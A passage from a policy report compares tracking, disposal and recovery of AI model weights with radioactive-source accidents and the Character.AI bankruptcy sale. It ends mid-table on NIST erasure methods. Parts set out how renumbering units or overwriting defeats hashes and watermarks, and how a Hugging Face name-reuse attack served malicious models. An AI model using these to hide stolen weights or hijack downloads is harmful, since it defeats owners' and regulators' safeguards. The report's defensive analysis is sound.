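Compression changes the hash permanently because rounding discards information, so converting the 8-bit numbers back to 16 bits doesn't restore the original values. Renumbering units also changes the hash. The units in many layers have no natural order, so someone can swap two of them, along with their connections to the layers before and after, and the model will still give practically the same answers.

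An adapter is a different problem because it leaves the hashes of the original weights unchanged. An inspector could confirm that a company holds exactly the registered weights and overlook a small file beside them that removes the model's refusals. A register therefore needs to list adapters and other derivatives when staff create them, and name the model each one came from. This depends on staff reporting what they make, since the hash of a fine-tuned model doesn't show which model it was made from.

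### A worked reconciliation

Suppose Alder Labs, the invented company in the sample register entry, has retired a model called Alder 5. Alder stores the model's 810 GB of weights as 27 files, or shards, of 30 GB each. The register lists one copy at site 1, a backup at site 2 and a copy at a partner's data centre. In January, staff search for files with the registered names.

| Location | Files listed | Files found |
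|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 27 | 54 |
| Site 2 | 27 | 0 |
| Partner | 27 | 27 |
| Total | 81 | 81 |

The register's total is right, but two of its three locations are wrong. A clean-up program deleted the backup at site 2, and an engineer moving files left a duplicate at site 1. Anyone who compared only the totals would approve the register, although Alder no longer has its own backup at a second site.

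Staff then ask for the hash of every file. The hash of one of the partner's 27 files doesn't match because a disk fault has damaged the file. Staff would not have found this by counting files, and Alder might have discovered it only when it needed that copy. Alder can easily fix the problem by sending the partner a good copy.

Four other problems are harder to find:

- A research team at site 1 has a copy under another name, split into 54 files of 15 GB. A search by name or file hash misses it. A search for large unlisted files finds it, and a hash of all the weights shows that it is Alder 5.
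- A test server at site 2 holds a 405 GB version compressed to 8 bits. The same search for large files finds it, but no hash matches, so staff have to ask whoever made it.
- The partner's system has backed up the partner's copy automatically. Alder can't search the partner's machines, so it will learn of the backup only if the partner looks for it or lets an inspector in.
- A former employee took a copy home on a drive last March. None of these checks will find it.

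On Alder's own machines, software that reads and hashes 1 GB per second can check a full copy in under 14 minutes. The main drawback is the security risk, because an encrypted archive has to be unlocked before anyone can hash the weights inside. Alder can instead hash the encrypted files and compare the results with hashes it recorded when it locked the archive. A match proves that the files haven't changed, but not that anyone still has the key.

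Alder's register helps staff catch careless mistakes such as the missing backup and the duplicate, and they can check any large file they find against it. If the international figures for radioactive sources are any guide, carelessness will cause most of the trouble. But the stolen copy may be the most dangerous, and it won't show up next January either, because all of Alder's own files will still be in place. Alder's best chance of catching the employee was an alarm or access log on the day of the copying.

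## What happens when the owner fails or walks away

A radioactive source or a stored model gets checked only if its owner still pays someone to check it. Some of the worst accidents with radioactive sources began after the owner had moved out or ceased to exist. AI companies also fail and sell their assets. In late 2026 a bankruptcy court in Delaware was overseeing the sale of the models owned by Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at $1 billion.

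### Goiânia, 1987

The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private clinic in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people. In June 1971 the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), which licensed radioactive sources in Brazil, approved the clinic's import of a caesium-137 source for treating cancer. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), a physicist and one of the doctors who owned the clinic were jointly responsible for meeting the terms of the licence, and had to tell CNEN about any significant change to the equipment or the premises.

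Around the end of 1985 the clinic stopped operating at its old site, and a new partnership took over premises elsewhere. The cobalt unit moved to the new site, but the caesium unit stayed behind. Ownership of the old clinic's contents was in dispute, and nobody gave CNEN the notice that the licence required. Demolition workers knocked down most of the building but left the treatment rooms standing, and vagrants apparently used them.

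About twenty months later, in September 1987, two men who had heard rumours of valuable equipment prised out the part of the machine that held the source and took it home in a wheelbarrow. Both were soon vomiting, which they blamed on food, and one was diagnosed with an allergic reaction. The other kept working at the metal in his garden. He punctured the capsule's millimetre-thick window with a screwdriver and scooped out some of the powder. He thought it might be gunpowder and tried to light it.

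On 18 September he sold the pieces to a junkyard manager, who noticed that night that the capsule glowed blue. Over the next three days neighbours and relatives came to look. People took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's six-year-old niece handled it while eating. His wife became convinced that the powder was making people ill, and on 28 September she took what was left by bus to the city's health department and told a doctor that it was "killing her family". She died, as did the niece and two of the manager's employees, who had worked on the pieces to get at the lead.

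The next morning a physicist who happened to be visiting the city borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium prospecting office. It went off the scale while he was still some distance from the building, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He arrived with the second meter just in time to stop the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

Besides the four deaths, 28 people suffered radiation burns. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found 249 of them contaminated. Workers demolished seven houses, and cleaning up the 93 grams of caesium chloride produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

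The law and the licence had already given several people and offices a duty or power that could have prevented this.

| Duty or power | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report the clinic's move and the change in the unit's status | The physicist and the doctor named in the licence | CNEN did not receive the required notice |
| Keep the source secure | The same two people | The unit stayed in a derelict building |
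| Inspect medical sites after licensing | The state's health secretary, to whom the federal ministry had passed the job in 1976 | States did this work to varying degrees, and nobody secured the unit |
| Regulate the security and disposal of sources | CNEN | It relied on licensees to report changes |

The IAEA places the professional and moral responsibility on the people named in the licence. Their duty didn't depend on who owned the machine. The ownership dispute may still have mattered, because it gave each side a reason to leave the unwanted machine for the other to deal with.

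The Brazilian system also made it easy for a clinic to say nothing. CNEN issued the licences, but health officials did the later inspections. If CNEN had asked licensees each year to confirm where each of their sources was, a missing reply from Goiânia would have been a warning.

### Samut Prakarn, Mayapuri and Lia

The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Samut Prakarn* (2002) describes how, in early 2000, a disused cobalt-60 treatment head in Thailand went from an unsecured store to a scrap dealer. Ten people received high doses, and three of them died within two months. An IAEA presentation lists doses for 52 emergency workers who helped recover the source, the highest being 32 millisieverts. The usual limit for radiation workers in the 1980s was 50 millisieverts a year. The presentation also notes that the events resembled those of an earlier accident in Istanbul. A disused machine needs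 to be secured as well as a working one, but its owner has less reason to pay for security once the machine stops earning money.

Delhi University was solvent and easy to find when its irradiator reached the Mayapuri scrap market in 2010. It had promised the atomic energy authorities that it would not resell the device, according to a minister quoted by The Hindu. But the machine had depended on one chemistry professor, who used it until he retired. The people disposing of old equipment didn't know about the university's promise, so it was of little use.

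The regulator had also lost track of the machine. The university had registered it with an older body, the Directorate of Radiological Protection, and nobody had opened the directorate's files until the accident. India Environment Portal's *Regulator’s failure in radiation mishap* cites sources at the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board who said the board had never inventoried equipment bought before its founding in 1983. Indian institutions had bought as many as six such irradiators between 1965 and 1975, and the board's secretary said three were safe and in working order.

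The board first heard of the accident from a hospital that was treating a scrap dealer, according to CAG's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012), a report by India's state auditor. The auditor also found that, for one class of industrial gauge, the board had carried out only 211 of the 2,135 inspections due over seven years. Those gauges differ from the university's irradiator, but a regulator that carries out so few inspections is unlikely to come across a forgotten machine.

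The source had become much weaker while the machine sat idle, but it still killed a man. An event report on the website of Laka, a Dutch documentation centre, gives its activity as 3,978 curies on import and 18.6 curies in 2010, a fall of 99.5 per cent. The remaining 18.6 curies, or 0.69 TBq, were still about 23 times the D value for cobalt-60. It is uncertain how long the machine had been idle. The same report gives about 15 years, but the 1985 date in other accounts implies 25.

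When three villagers gathering firewood found two metal objects in the forest at Lia, Georgia, on 2 December 2001, the objects' owner, the Soviet Union, had been gone for ten years. The IAEA identifies the objects as strontium-90 sources with an activity of 1,295 TBq. They came from Soviet generators that had turned the strontium's heat into electricity. Amusing Planet's *The Radiological Incident in Lia, Georgia* (2020) reports that the installation originally had eight sources and that searchers had found only six. One of the men recovered within a month, another needed nearly a year and a half in hospital, and the third died after more than two years of treatment.

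In an earlier accident at Lilo, Georgia, 11 people suffered severe skin injuries after long exposure to radioactive sources. The site's previous owner had abandoned the sources there without transferring them to the new owner, according to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Lilo*. When this happens, the new owner can take over a site without knowing what is on it.

### Take-back, guarantees and a custodian of last resort

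One remedy is to make the supplier take the source back. In India, the regulator consented to new cobalt for an irradiator on condition that the old cobalt went back to its original supplier. This gives the regulator leverage over users who want to keep their machines running. But the condition had no effect when it was most needed, because Delhi University had stopped using its machine and didn't need new cobalt.

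Take-back also requires an identifiable supplier that still exists. In Goiânia, one Italian company had designed the machine and another had sold it, but the source probably came from the Oak Ridge laboratory in the United States. Investigators never learned its serial number. At Lia, both the owner and the state that had supplied the sources were gone.

A deposit or financial guarantee can pay for disposal after a firm has failed, which is why European governments must require one, or an equivalent, before they authorise a high-activity source. It has two weaknesses:

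- The sum usually reflects the cost of disposal, which can be far below the cost of an accident. The 2019 accident at the University of Washington led to $156 million in costs, although the amount of caesium that escaped was below the Category 3 limit.
- Money doesn't create a disposal site. An American firm could set aside plenty for its foreign americium-241 and still have no permanent place to send it.

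Limits on storage time are meant to force a decision while the owner is still solvent and someone remembers what the object is. Either American limit, the current two years or the proposed 36 months for certain devices, would have expired long before the Delhi auction. But a limit works only if somebody notices when use ends, and the American tracking system doesn't require a report when it does.

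When these measures fail, the state has to step in, as it did at Mayapuri. The authorities there recovered all 112 pieces of cobalt and sent them to the Narora nuclear power station for safekeeping. They compared the radioactivity of the pieces with what the machine should have contained. The recovery worked, but it began only after people were ill.

In Goiânia the government took charge of the waste but then couldn't agree where to put it. CNEN's staff saw at once that they needed a storage site, and building one was not particularly difficult technically. But politicians delayed the choice, and many residents opposed keeping the waste anywhere in the state. The government eventually chose a temporary site 20 km from the city, for use for up to two years. When the IAEA published its report in September 1988, Brazil still hadn't chosen a permanent site, and engineers expected some of the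 containers to corrode within a few years.

Model weights are easier to dispose of than radioactive sources. Deleting them costs little, needs no burial site and provokes no protests from neighbours, so a financial guarantee too small to cover burying caesium could easily cover erasing files. The expensive part is keeping staff and security in place until someone with the authority chooses between deletion, sale and storage.

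### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, let users create chatbots with their own personalities and talk to them. McKim (2026) recounts in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* that Google later hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology.

Disney did something similar in September 2026, when it hired Character.AI's chief executive and offered jobs to 66 of the company's roughly 86 staff, according to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *一度与GPT齐名的公司，差点把2100万个账户的隐私偷偷卖了* (2026). Disney also wanted a licence to the technology, but insisted on getting it through a bankruptcy sale, which would help separate the licence from the company's lawsuits. Character.AI had 18 full-time employees when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. As in Goiânia, the part somebody wanted had gone elsewhere, and a much smaller group was left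 with the rest.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, plus certain legal claims, for $20 million. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the brand, apps and AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The judge was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expected to complete them around the end of the month.

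Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, the day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. New companies are common in such deals, and nothing suggests that this one is unfit to hold the models. But the seller of a Category 2 radioactive source would have had to confirm the buyer's licence with the authorities, and buying model weights requires no licence.

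Most of the public argument has been about users' conversations. More than 40 attorneys general objected to the sale terms, and they count over 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the standard contract for bidders other than Disney had none of the nine conditions the states set in October. The assets were to be sold "as is", and the list of assets was blank. Any protection would therefore have to come from the court's order or from changes the parties negotiated later. The parties did agree that no accounts or associated data of users under 18 would go to the buyer.

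That exclusion doesn't cover what the models may have learned from those users. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) points out that deleting a child's chats doesn't prove that a model trained on them has lost the information. On 20 November, the states asked the judge to keep certain sensitive data and the models trained on it out of the sale, citing the FTC's orders against Everalbum and WW. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models.

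According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are accurate, a judge could use them to separate the affected models from the rest. Without such records, a judge would have to choose between selling every model and selling none, so even a company that never expects to fail has a good reason to keep them.

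The sale also doesn't determine how many copies of the weights exist. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale of assets "free and clear" of claims, which concerns ownership, so the seller will still have its files unless somebody deletes them. Disney and Google may also have copies, if their licences extend to the weights. In the worst case, a backup would remain with a company that has no staff or business, and those weights would be abandoned even though the court had supervised every step.

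Character.AI's models are built for conversation and mainly raise concerns about privacy rather than cyberattacks or weapons. The same procedure would apply to a bankrupt laboratory with a more dangerous archive. In this case an official appointed an ombudsman to protect consumers' privacy, but nobody had the equivalent job for the security of the weights.

Under American bankruptcy law, the person managing a bankrupt estate can normally abandon property that is a burden or worth too little to sell. But in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), a case about oil contaminated with toxic chemicals, the Supreme Court ruled that the manager may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. Caesium is plainly such a hazard, but it is less clear that model weights are.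 Although California's SB 53 recognises that storing a frontier model can contribute to a catastrophe, it contains no rule on how to dispose of one. A legislature that wanted to stop a bankrupt laboratory from abandoning its archived weights would need to write that rule.

### Acquisitions, unpaid bills and closed research groups

In an acquisition, who is responsible for the weights depends largely on the legal form of the deal. If the buyer purchases the company's shares, the company keeps its files and promises under a new owner. If the buyer purchases only assets, it takes the weights, but most of the promises remain with the seller. The arrangements that Google and Disney made with Character.AI carry a different risk, because the engineers leave while the files stay. The remaining staff may not know what an oddly named folder contains or which backup holds the only complete copy.

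If the owner stops paying its cloud bill, the hosting company will usually suspend the account and, after a period set in the contract, delete its contents. A historically important model could disappear this way without anyone deciding to destroy it. But copies may survive for a while in the host's backups, and the host probably doesn't know that they are model weights.

If the weights are encrypted, the outcome depends on where the developer kept the key. Anyone who takes over the hosting account gets a working model if the key is stored there, but if the developer kept the key elsewhere and loses it, the host has only a file that nobody can use. A developer can prepare cheaply by keeping the key apart from the files and arranging for the host to contact a second organisation before it deletes anything.

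Research groups that close resemble the chemistry department in Delhi. A professor retires or a grant ends, and the weights stay on a university server under the account of a student who has left. The university still exists and probably still owns the weights, so by definition they are dormant, not abandoned, but nobody may know about them until an administrator clears the disk or sells the machine. The remedy is to name an office, not a person, as the custodian, and to require that office to decide what to keep when the grant ends. Delhi University's undertaking shows why the office that handles old equipment should also get a copy of the record.

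### A promise that ends with the company

Anthropic has promised to keep its models for at least as long as the company exists. That limit isn't an urgent weakness, since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an opening valuation of about $2 trillion, as 字母榜 notes. But few companies last a century, and a promise to preserve something for historians should last longer than the company that made it.

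It can also be unclear when a company's "lifetime" ends. If Character.AI's sale goes ahead as planned, the company could still exist in January 2027 with money but no models. If it had made a promise like Anthropic's, it would have nothing left to preserve, and the buyer would have made no promise. A stronger promise would bar the company from selling the weights unless the buyer accepted the same commitment in writing.

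A named successor could take over when the company can no longer look after the weights. The successor would have to agree beforehand and have secure storage. A national library could keep an obsolete chatbot, but few libraries could protect a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service. A government laboratory could protect it better, but the state would then have a powerful model, which it would be much more tempted to use than a drum of caesium.

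American bankruptcy law generally disregards contract terms that take property from a company because it has filed for bankruptcy, so a plan to transfer the weights to a successor upon filing might fail. Because weights can be copied, the company can avoid this by giving the successor an encrypted copy years earlier and dividing the key among several organisations, so that no single one can run the model. Creditors might still object that a second copy makes the original less valuable, but their objection would be weaker the earlier the company had handed over the copy.

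Escrow works in a similar way, but it is weak here because the customer who pays the fees has gone. The company would need to pay in advance and name someone who could move the copy if the escrow firm failed too.

Deletion needs much less money than lasting custody. Suppose that guarding a small archive properly costs $3 million a year, and that money set aside earns 3 per cent a year above inflation. Both figures are only illustrations. The sum needed to guard the archive for ever is the yearly cost divided by the return:

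$3 million ÷ 0.03 = $100 million

| Plan | Money needed at the start |
|---|---|
| Guard for one year, then delete | $3 million |
| Guard for 30 years, then delete | About $59 million |
| Guard indefinitely | $100 million |

One year should normally be enough for an orderly decision. Character.AI expected to complete the sales 80 days after its filing. Several laboratories could share a vault and split the cost of longer custody, though a shared vault would be a more attractive target for thieves.

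A deletion fund has to be out of reach of the company's creditors, or they will claim it. The creditors may also want the models. Character.AI's models were part of a deal worth over $32 million, and a manager who erased such an asset just before bankruptcy could expect to be sued and might also breach a duty to preserve evidence. If regulators want a dangerous model deleted when its owner fails, they should impose that obligation while the owner is still solvent, so that lenders and investors know they can't count on selling the model.

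Old checkpoints and test versions are worth little to creditors, and a solvent company can delete them at any time. If it puts this off, whoever remains has to do it later. At Character.AI, that was 18 people who also had to run a business and manage a bankruptcy.

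## Whether lost copies can be found and recovered

When an owner fails or forgets what it has, somebody else has to find what it left behind. People searching for radioactive sources have a great advantage because detectors can pick up gamma radiation from a distance. A file of weights emits no comparable signal. But detectors alone have found fewer lost sources than one might expect. Luck, paperwork and people's memories have also helped, and a search for lost weights would depend on them.

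### Ciudad Juárez, 1984

In 1977 a hospital in Lubbock, Texas, sold a cobalt-60 treatment machine to an equipment dealer, which soon exported it to a clinic in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident*, the clinic had asked the Mexican authorities about a licence and learned the requirements. It apparently did not pursue the licence further, and it put the machine in a warehouse.

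About six years later an electrician from the clinic and others took the machine apart, and on 6 December 1983 a scrapyard bought the pieces. Somebody had deliberately broken open the capsule, which held about 6,000 cobalt pellets, each a millimetre across. Some pellets fell from the truck onto the streets. The scrapyard's magnet scattered others among the steel, and within days two foundries had melted them into reinforcing bars and cast-iron table bases.

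On 16 January 1984 a truck delivering some of the bars took a wrong turn and drove past a radiation monitor on a road at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. The monitor triggered a camera, and investigators traced the truck to a steel company in Albuquerque. If the driver had taken the right route, the truck would not have passed the monitor. By then the pellets had been loose for about six weeks, and the machine had been outside regulatory control for more than six years.

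After that, the search relied mainly on sales records. State officials used distributors' customer lists to track down the bars. The company that made the table bases produced a computer list of 33,000 castings sent to 1,400 customers in all 50 states, and inspectors with radiation meters found about 2,500 contaminated ones in 40 states. The bars were harder to account for because contaminated and clean steel had been mixed. The commission could only estimate that between 500 and 931 tons of contaminated bar had entered the country. Some of it stayed in finished buildings, where the commission considered the remaining risk insignificant.

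### What a radiation monitor can miss

Many scrapyards and border crossings now have monitors, which sound an alarm when a passing vehicle raises the radiation reading above its normal background level. A single Juárez pellet gave off about 25 roentgens an hour at a distance of 5 cm. Radiation from a small object weakens with the square of the distance, so at 5 metres the reading would be:

25 × (0.05 ÷ 5)² = 0.0025 roentgens an hour

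That is still roughly a hundred times natural background. But a treatment machine has heavy shielding to keep radiation in, and a source still inside that shielding, or under a load of steel, may pass a monitor unnoticed.

In May 1998 the Acerinox scrap plant in southern Spain melted a caesium source that its monitors had missed. Detectors in the chimney also missed the resulting cloud, which monitoring stations in France, Italy, Switzerland, Germany and Austria eventually picked up.

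### Western Australia, 2023

The search for a caesium capsule in Western Australia was simpler because searchers knew what was missing and which road it had travelled. The capsule belonged to a gauge at one of Rio Tinto's iron ore mines. *Lost Radioactive Source Capsule January 2023* (Harris, 2023) gives the company's account. The gauge had come apart once before, in December 2022, and a contractor had reassembled it and packed it for the journey to Perth. During the journey, between 12 and 15 January, vibration shook the gauge apart inside its packaging. A loose bolt widened its hole in the package, and the capsule fell out.

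Nobody noticed the loss until 25 January, when the contractor reported that the gauge was damaged and the source missing. The New Daily (2023) reported that crews then spent six days searching the 1,400 km route. They found the capsule on 1 February, two metres from the highway, according to Fortune (2023). It had been lost for 17 to 20 days. The Radiological Council of Western Australia's *Information for community members regarding safety of missing radiological capsule* (2023) confirms that it was intact and had contaminated nothing.

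The delay of about ten days between delivery and discovery was avoidable. Harris suggests that whoever receives a damaged gauge should compare the radiation outside the package with the reading taken before departure. A drop would show immediately that the source was missing. A similar check would not reveal stolen weights, because encrypted drives look the same on arrival whether or not somebody copied them on the way.

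An expert quoted by The New Daily said that a surprisingly large number of lost sources are never found. Most searches start with less than the Australian searchers had, which was a route, a date range and a strong signal.

### Indonesia, 2025

In early August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration detected caesium-137 in one sample of frozen shrimp from Indonesia (FDA). Investigators found low levels of it in a blower and a ventilator at the shrimp plant. They then widened the search to two kilometres and found higher radiation at a scrap pile outside the plant and at a nearby steel smelter, PT Peter Metal Technology (Tempo, *Did Indonesia's Shrimp Radioactive Contamination Come from a Neighboring Factory?*).

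The smelter's paperwork did not identify the source's owner. Pratiwi (2025), in *Indonesia*, reports that the smelter had bought about 3,450 tons of material, from 66 suppliers in 2024 and 82 in 2025. Kemenko Pangan (2025), Indonesia's coordinating ministry for food, provisionally concludes that used industrial equipment containing caesium got into domestic scrap after its owners failed to store or dispose of it properly. No public account names those owners, so nobody can say how long the source had been out of control. The smelter ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and had already closed when the American test came back. The contamination could therefore have gone unnoticed for up to 11 months after the caesium reached the furnace, in addition to the time the equipment had already been missing.

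The material still caused problems after it was found. The authorities gathered more than 1,130 tonnes of contaminated scrap and stored it at the smelter. In December 2025, police arrested four people for allegedly stealing some of it (The Jakarta Post's *Four arrested for allegedly stealing radioactive scrap metal in Cikande* (2025)).

| Case | What revealed the loss | Time out of control |
|---|---|---|
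| Ciudad Juárez | A truck took a wrong turn past a monitor | Over six years without a licence, then about six weeks loose |
| Western Australia | The contractor found the source missing from its gauge | 17 to 20 days, at least ten of them unnoticed |
| Indonesia | A food test in another country | Unknown |

In Juárez and Indonesia, the alarm came from a place unconnected to the owner, and only after the source had broken up and spread. Neither owner had reported anything missing.

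### Searching without an alarm

Regulators can also look for radioactive sources before anything goes wrong. They begin with what the IAEA calls an administrative search, which means reading old records and questioning people. Once they have a lead, they send out teams with detectors. Some regulators also offer an amnesty so that people can hand over unlicensed sources without a penalty, but this only works if those people know what they have.

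Moldova had to do this with very few records. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the files on its radioactive sources did not pass to the new states, and many of the specialists who remembered the sources emigrated, as Kalinina-Pohl, Duitsman and Balan, in *Radioactive Investigators*, explain. The regulator has only a handful of staff. Working with an American research centre, it tried some unusual methods, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Discovering Orphan Radioactive Sources in Moldova* describes:

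- Researchers mapped more than 1,000 people on social media to work out who might remember a source at an old workplace. They surveyed 48 current and former employees and regulators, and the answers led to more than 500 sources. One find was a box of smoke detectors containing plutonium-239 that had sat in the capital for decades.
- An inspector watching a YouTube video about a brewery noticed a radiation symbol on a machine. The brewery had no licence, and inspectors recovered five unregistered sources.
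- Satellite pictures showed retired Soviet military helicopters on display at a wedding venue and a private museum. The venue's helicopter still had a strontium-90 source in its ice detector. The inspectors built a drone to get a closer look at the museum. Searches of similar places turned up more than 30 sources.

These were mostly weak sources, and the counts don't show how many remain. Still, the survey of 48 people found far more than the satellite images did. In Georgia, which also inherited Soviet equipment, searchers have found more than 45,000 disused sources, according to the IAEA.

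The American Off-Site Source Recovery Program works on a similar scale, but it mainly collects unwanted sources from known holders, including material that commercial disposal sites won't take. Tyler (2018), in *Careful with Hot Objects*, put the total at more than 41,000 sources from over 1,400 sites in twenty years. The programme now reports more than 48,000 from 1,770 sites, in every state and 29 foreign countries. That is about 7,000 more in eight years, or fewer than 900 a year, compared with some 2,000 a year before. The slowdown may mean that the easiest material has gone, or just that the programme now concentrates on larger devices, but after almost thirty years there are still unwanted sources to collect.

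### What might give a copy of weights away

Investigators looking for weights can use the Moldovan approach with little change. They can ask former engineers which machines they used, search payment records for forgotten storage accounts, and follow transfer logs from one computer to the next, as the Australian crews followed the highway. Whether they can recognise a copy depends on how much of it they can examine.

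| Where the copy is | What an outsider can examine | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| On a public repository | The whole file | Hash, watermark or comparison of weights |
| Behind somebody's online service | Only its answers | Comparison of answers |
| Running privately | Nothing | A log, an informant or a police search |
| On a drive in a drawer | Nothing | An informant or a police search |

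A hash recognises only an exact copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that can still work after some alteration: marking the weights beforehand, and testing afterwards whether one model came from another. It adds that people share weights on dark-web forums as well as mainstream sites, which limits where either method can be used.

### Watermarks in the weights

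A watermark is a hidden pattern that the developer puts into a model's weights. In one common design, the developer chooses a list of weights, *w*, to carry a message written in bits, and keeps a secret list of vectors, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each with as many entries as *w*. During training, the developer adjusts *w* very slightly so that each dot product *x*ⱼ · *w* is positive if the *j*th bit of the message is 1 and negative if it is 0. This hardly changes the model's answers. To read the message, the developer recalculates the dot products and checks their signs.

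An unrelated model would match each bit of a 64-bit mark about half the time, so its chance of matching all 64 is about 1 in 2⁶⁴. Even if compression or further training flips six bits, the copy still matches 58, and only about one in 220 billion unrelated models would match at least that many by chance.

A developer could give each custodian a differently marked copy. If one leaked, the mark would show whose copy it was, which a shared hash can't do. The register would then need a separate hash for every copy.

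The method has gaps. Nobody can add a mark to a copy that has already gone missing, so most old weights that lack one will never have one. A thief who suspects a mark can try to overwrite it, or renumber the units in each layer, which scrambles the pattern until the owner works out the original order. The most important gap is that the owner can read this kind of mark only from the file itself. Like the serial number on a radioactive capsule, it lets searchers identify what they have found but does not help them find it.

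### Testing whether one model came from another

Tests of whether one model descends from another also work on models that nobody marked in advance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of weights directly. Since the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, two models trained separately should not line up unit by unit. The test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one of them many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the original order will match better than all of 99 shuffled versions.

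The researchers tried this on 21 open models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could defeat the basic version by shuffling the units, so the researchers built a second version that first matches units by how they respond to text. They used it to identify which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The second version gives no exact probability. Also, 21 well-known models are a much easier set than a repository full of merged and relabelled ones.

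If the suspect model is available only as an online service, a tester has to work from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to do this. The tester gives the suspect and its possible parent the same prompts and counts how often both choose the same next word, then compares the suspect with a group of unrelated models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more than with any of the others, it is probably a derivative. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives.

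These models had at most 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The tester also needs the possible parent model, or at least its answers to the same prompts. A developer that has deleted every copy of a retired model may have nothing left to compare with a suspected leak, unless it kept a set of prompts and the model's answers.

### Scanning public repositories

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, so a search there would have to be automated. Suppose a repository holds a million models, 1,000 of which derive from a stolen one, and a test catches 85 per cent of the derivatives and wrongly flags an illustrative 0.5 per cent of the rest. The test would flag 850 derivatives and 4,995 other models.

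Real derivatives flagged = 1,000 × 0.85 = 850

Unrelated models flagged = 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

Only about one in seven flagged models would be a real derivative, even though the test wrongly flags just one unrelated model in 200. Accuracy is higher in published benchmarks partly because derivatives are much more common there than they would be in a search for one stolen model. The quick test would still be useful, because the scanner could use it to cut a million models to about 5,800, then download those and compare their weights. Since most derivatives state which model they came from, the scanner could also start with the flagged models that name no parent or whose stated parent doesn't fit.

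A clean scan would show only that nobody had posted a recognisable copy where the scanner looked. It would miss a copy on the drive that the former Alder Labs employee keeps at home. Radiation monitors can similarly miss shielded sources, but a shield is heavy and somebody may eventually open it. Encryption is free, and an encrypted file can stay on an ordinary drive for as long as the drive lasts.

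### What happens after withdrawal

Even when the owner knows which file has leaked, it usually can't recover every copy. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models whose weights it meant to give only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted a link that let anyone download the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server holding it. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files or linked to them, but within weeks hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops. Marking each recipient's copy differently might have helped Meta identify who leaked the model, but it would not have helped Meta recover the leaked copies.

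Withdrawn datasets have also stayed in circulation. In 2019 Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of faces, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, made from surveillance footage of its campus. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that researchers went on using both. Copies remained online, and other people had built new datasets from them under new names, so a researcher could use the images without knowing they had been withdrawn.

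Recovery went better in Juárez because the foundries' customers wanted to get rid of the radioactive steel, and the table company replaced their table bases. Someone who has downloaded a useful model has no such reason to give it up. A repository that logged who downloaded a file before its removal could still do part of what the table company did. It could at least write to those people, although it couldn't trace the copies they had passed on.

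Withdrawing a model can also create a security risk. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an owner deletes an account, somebody else may be able to register the same name and put a different model at the old address. Programs that still request the old model then download the new one. The researchers took over abandoned names and uploaded models containing hidden code, which gave them access to machines on Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to models by names vulnerable to the same attack.

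An investigator who searches by name could find a different file at a deleted model's address and wrongly conclude that the original weights were still there. The original weights might be on the same site under a name nobody would think to look for. Comparing the file's hash with the one in the register would expose the substitute, provided that someone recorded the original hash before the owner deleted the account.

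## Whether destruction and retention can be proved

A search that finds no copies of a model does not show that none exist, so a developer that has deleted a model may be unable to prove it. Proving that a model still exists is much easier, because one copy is enough and its holder can answer questions about the file.

### Erasing the devices

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* is the current American guidance on erasing data. Its second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. The public draft of that revision, released in July, assumes that an organisation already knows where its sensitive data is, and warns that one without this knowledge will probably lose control of some of the data. Deletion therefore starts with finding the copies, and a reconciled register is the best place to begin.

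The next step is to erase the devices that hold them. An ordinary delete command usually removes only the file's entry in the drive's index, and the data stays in place until something overwrites it. The draft describes three stronger methods:

| Method | What staff do | Result |
|---|---|---|
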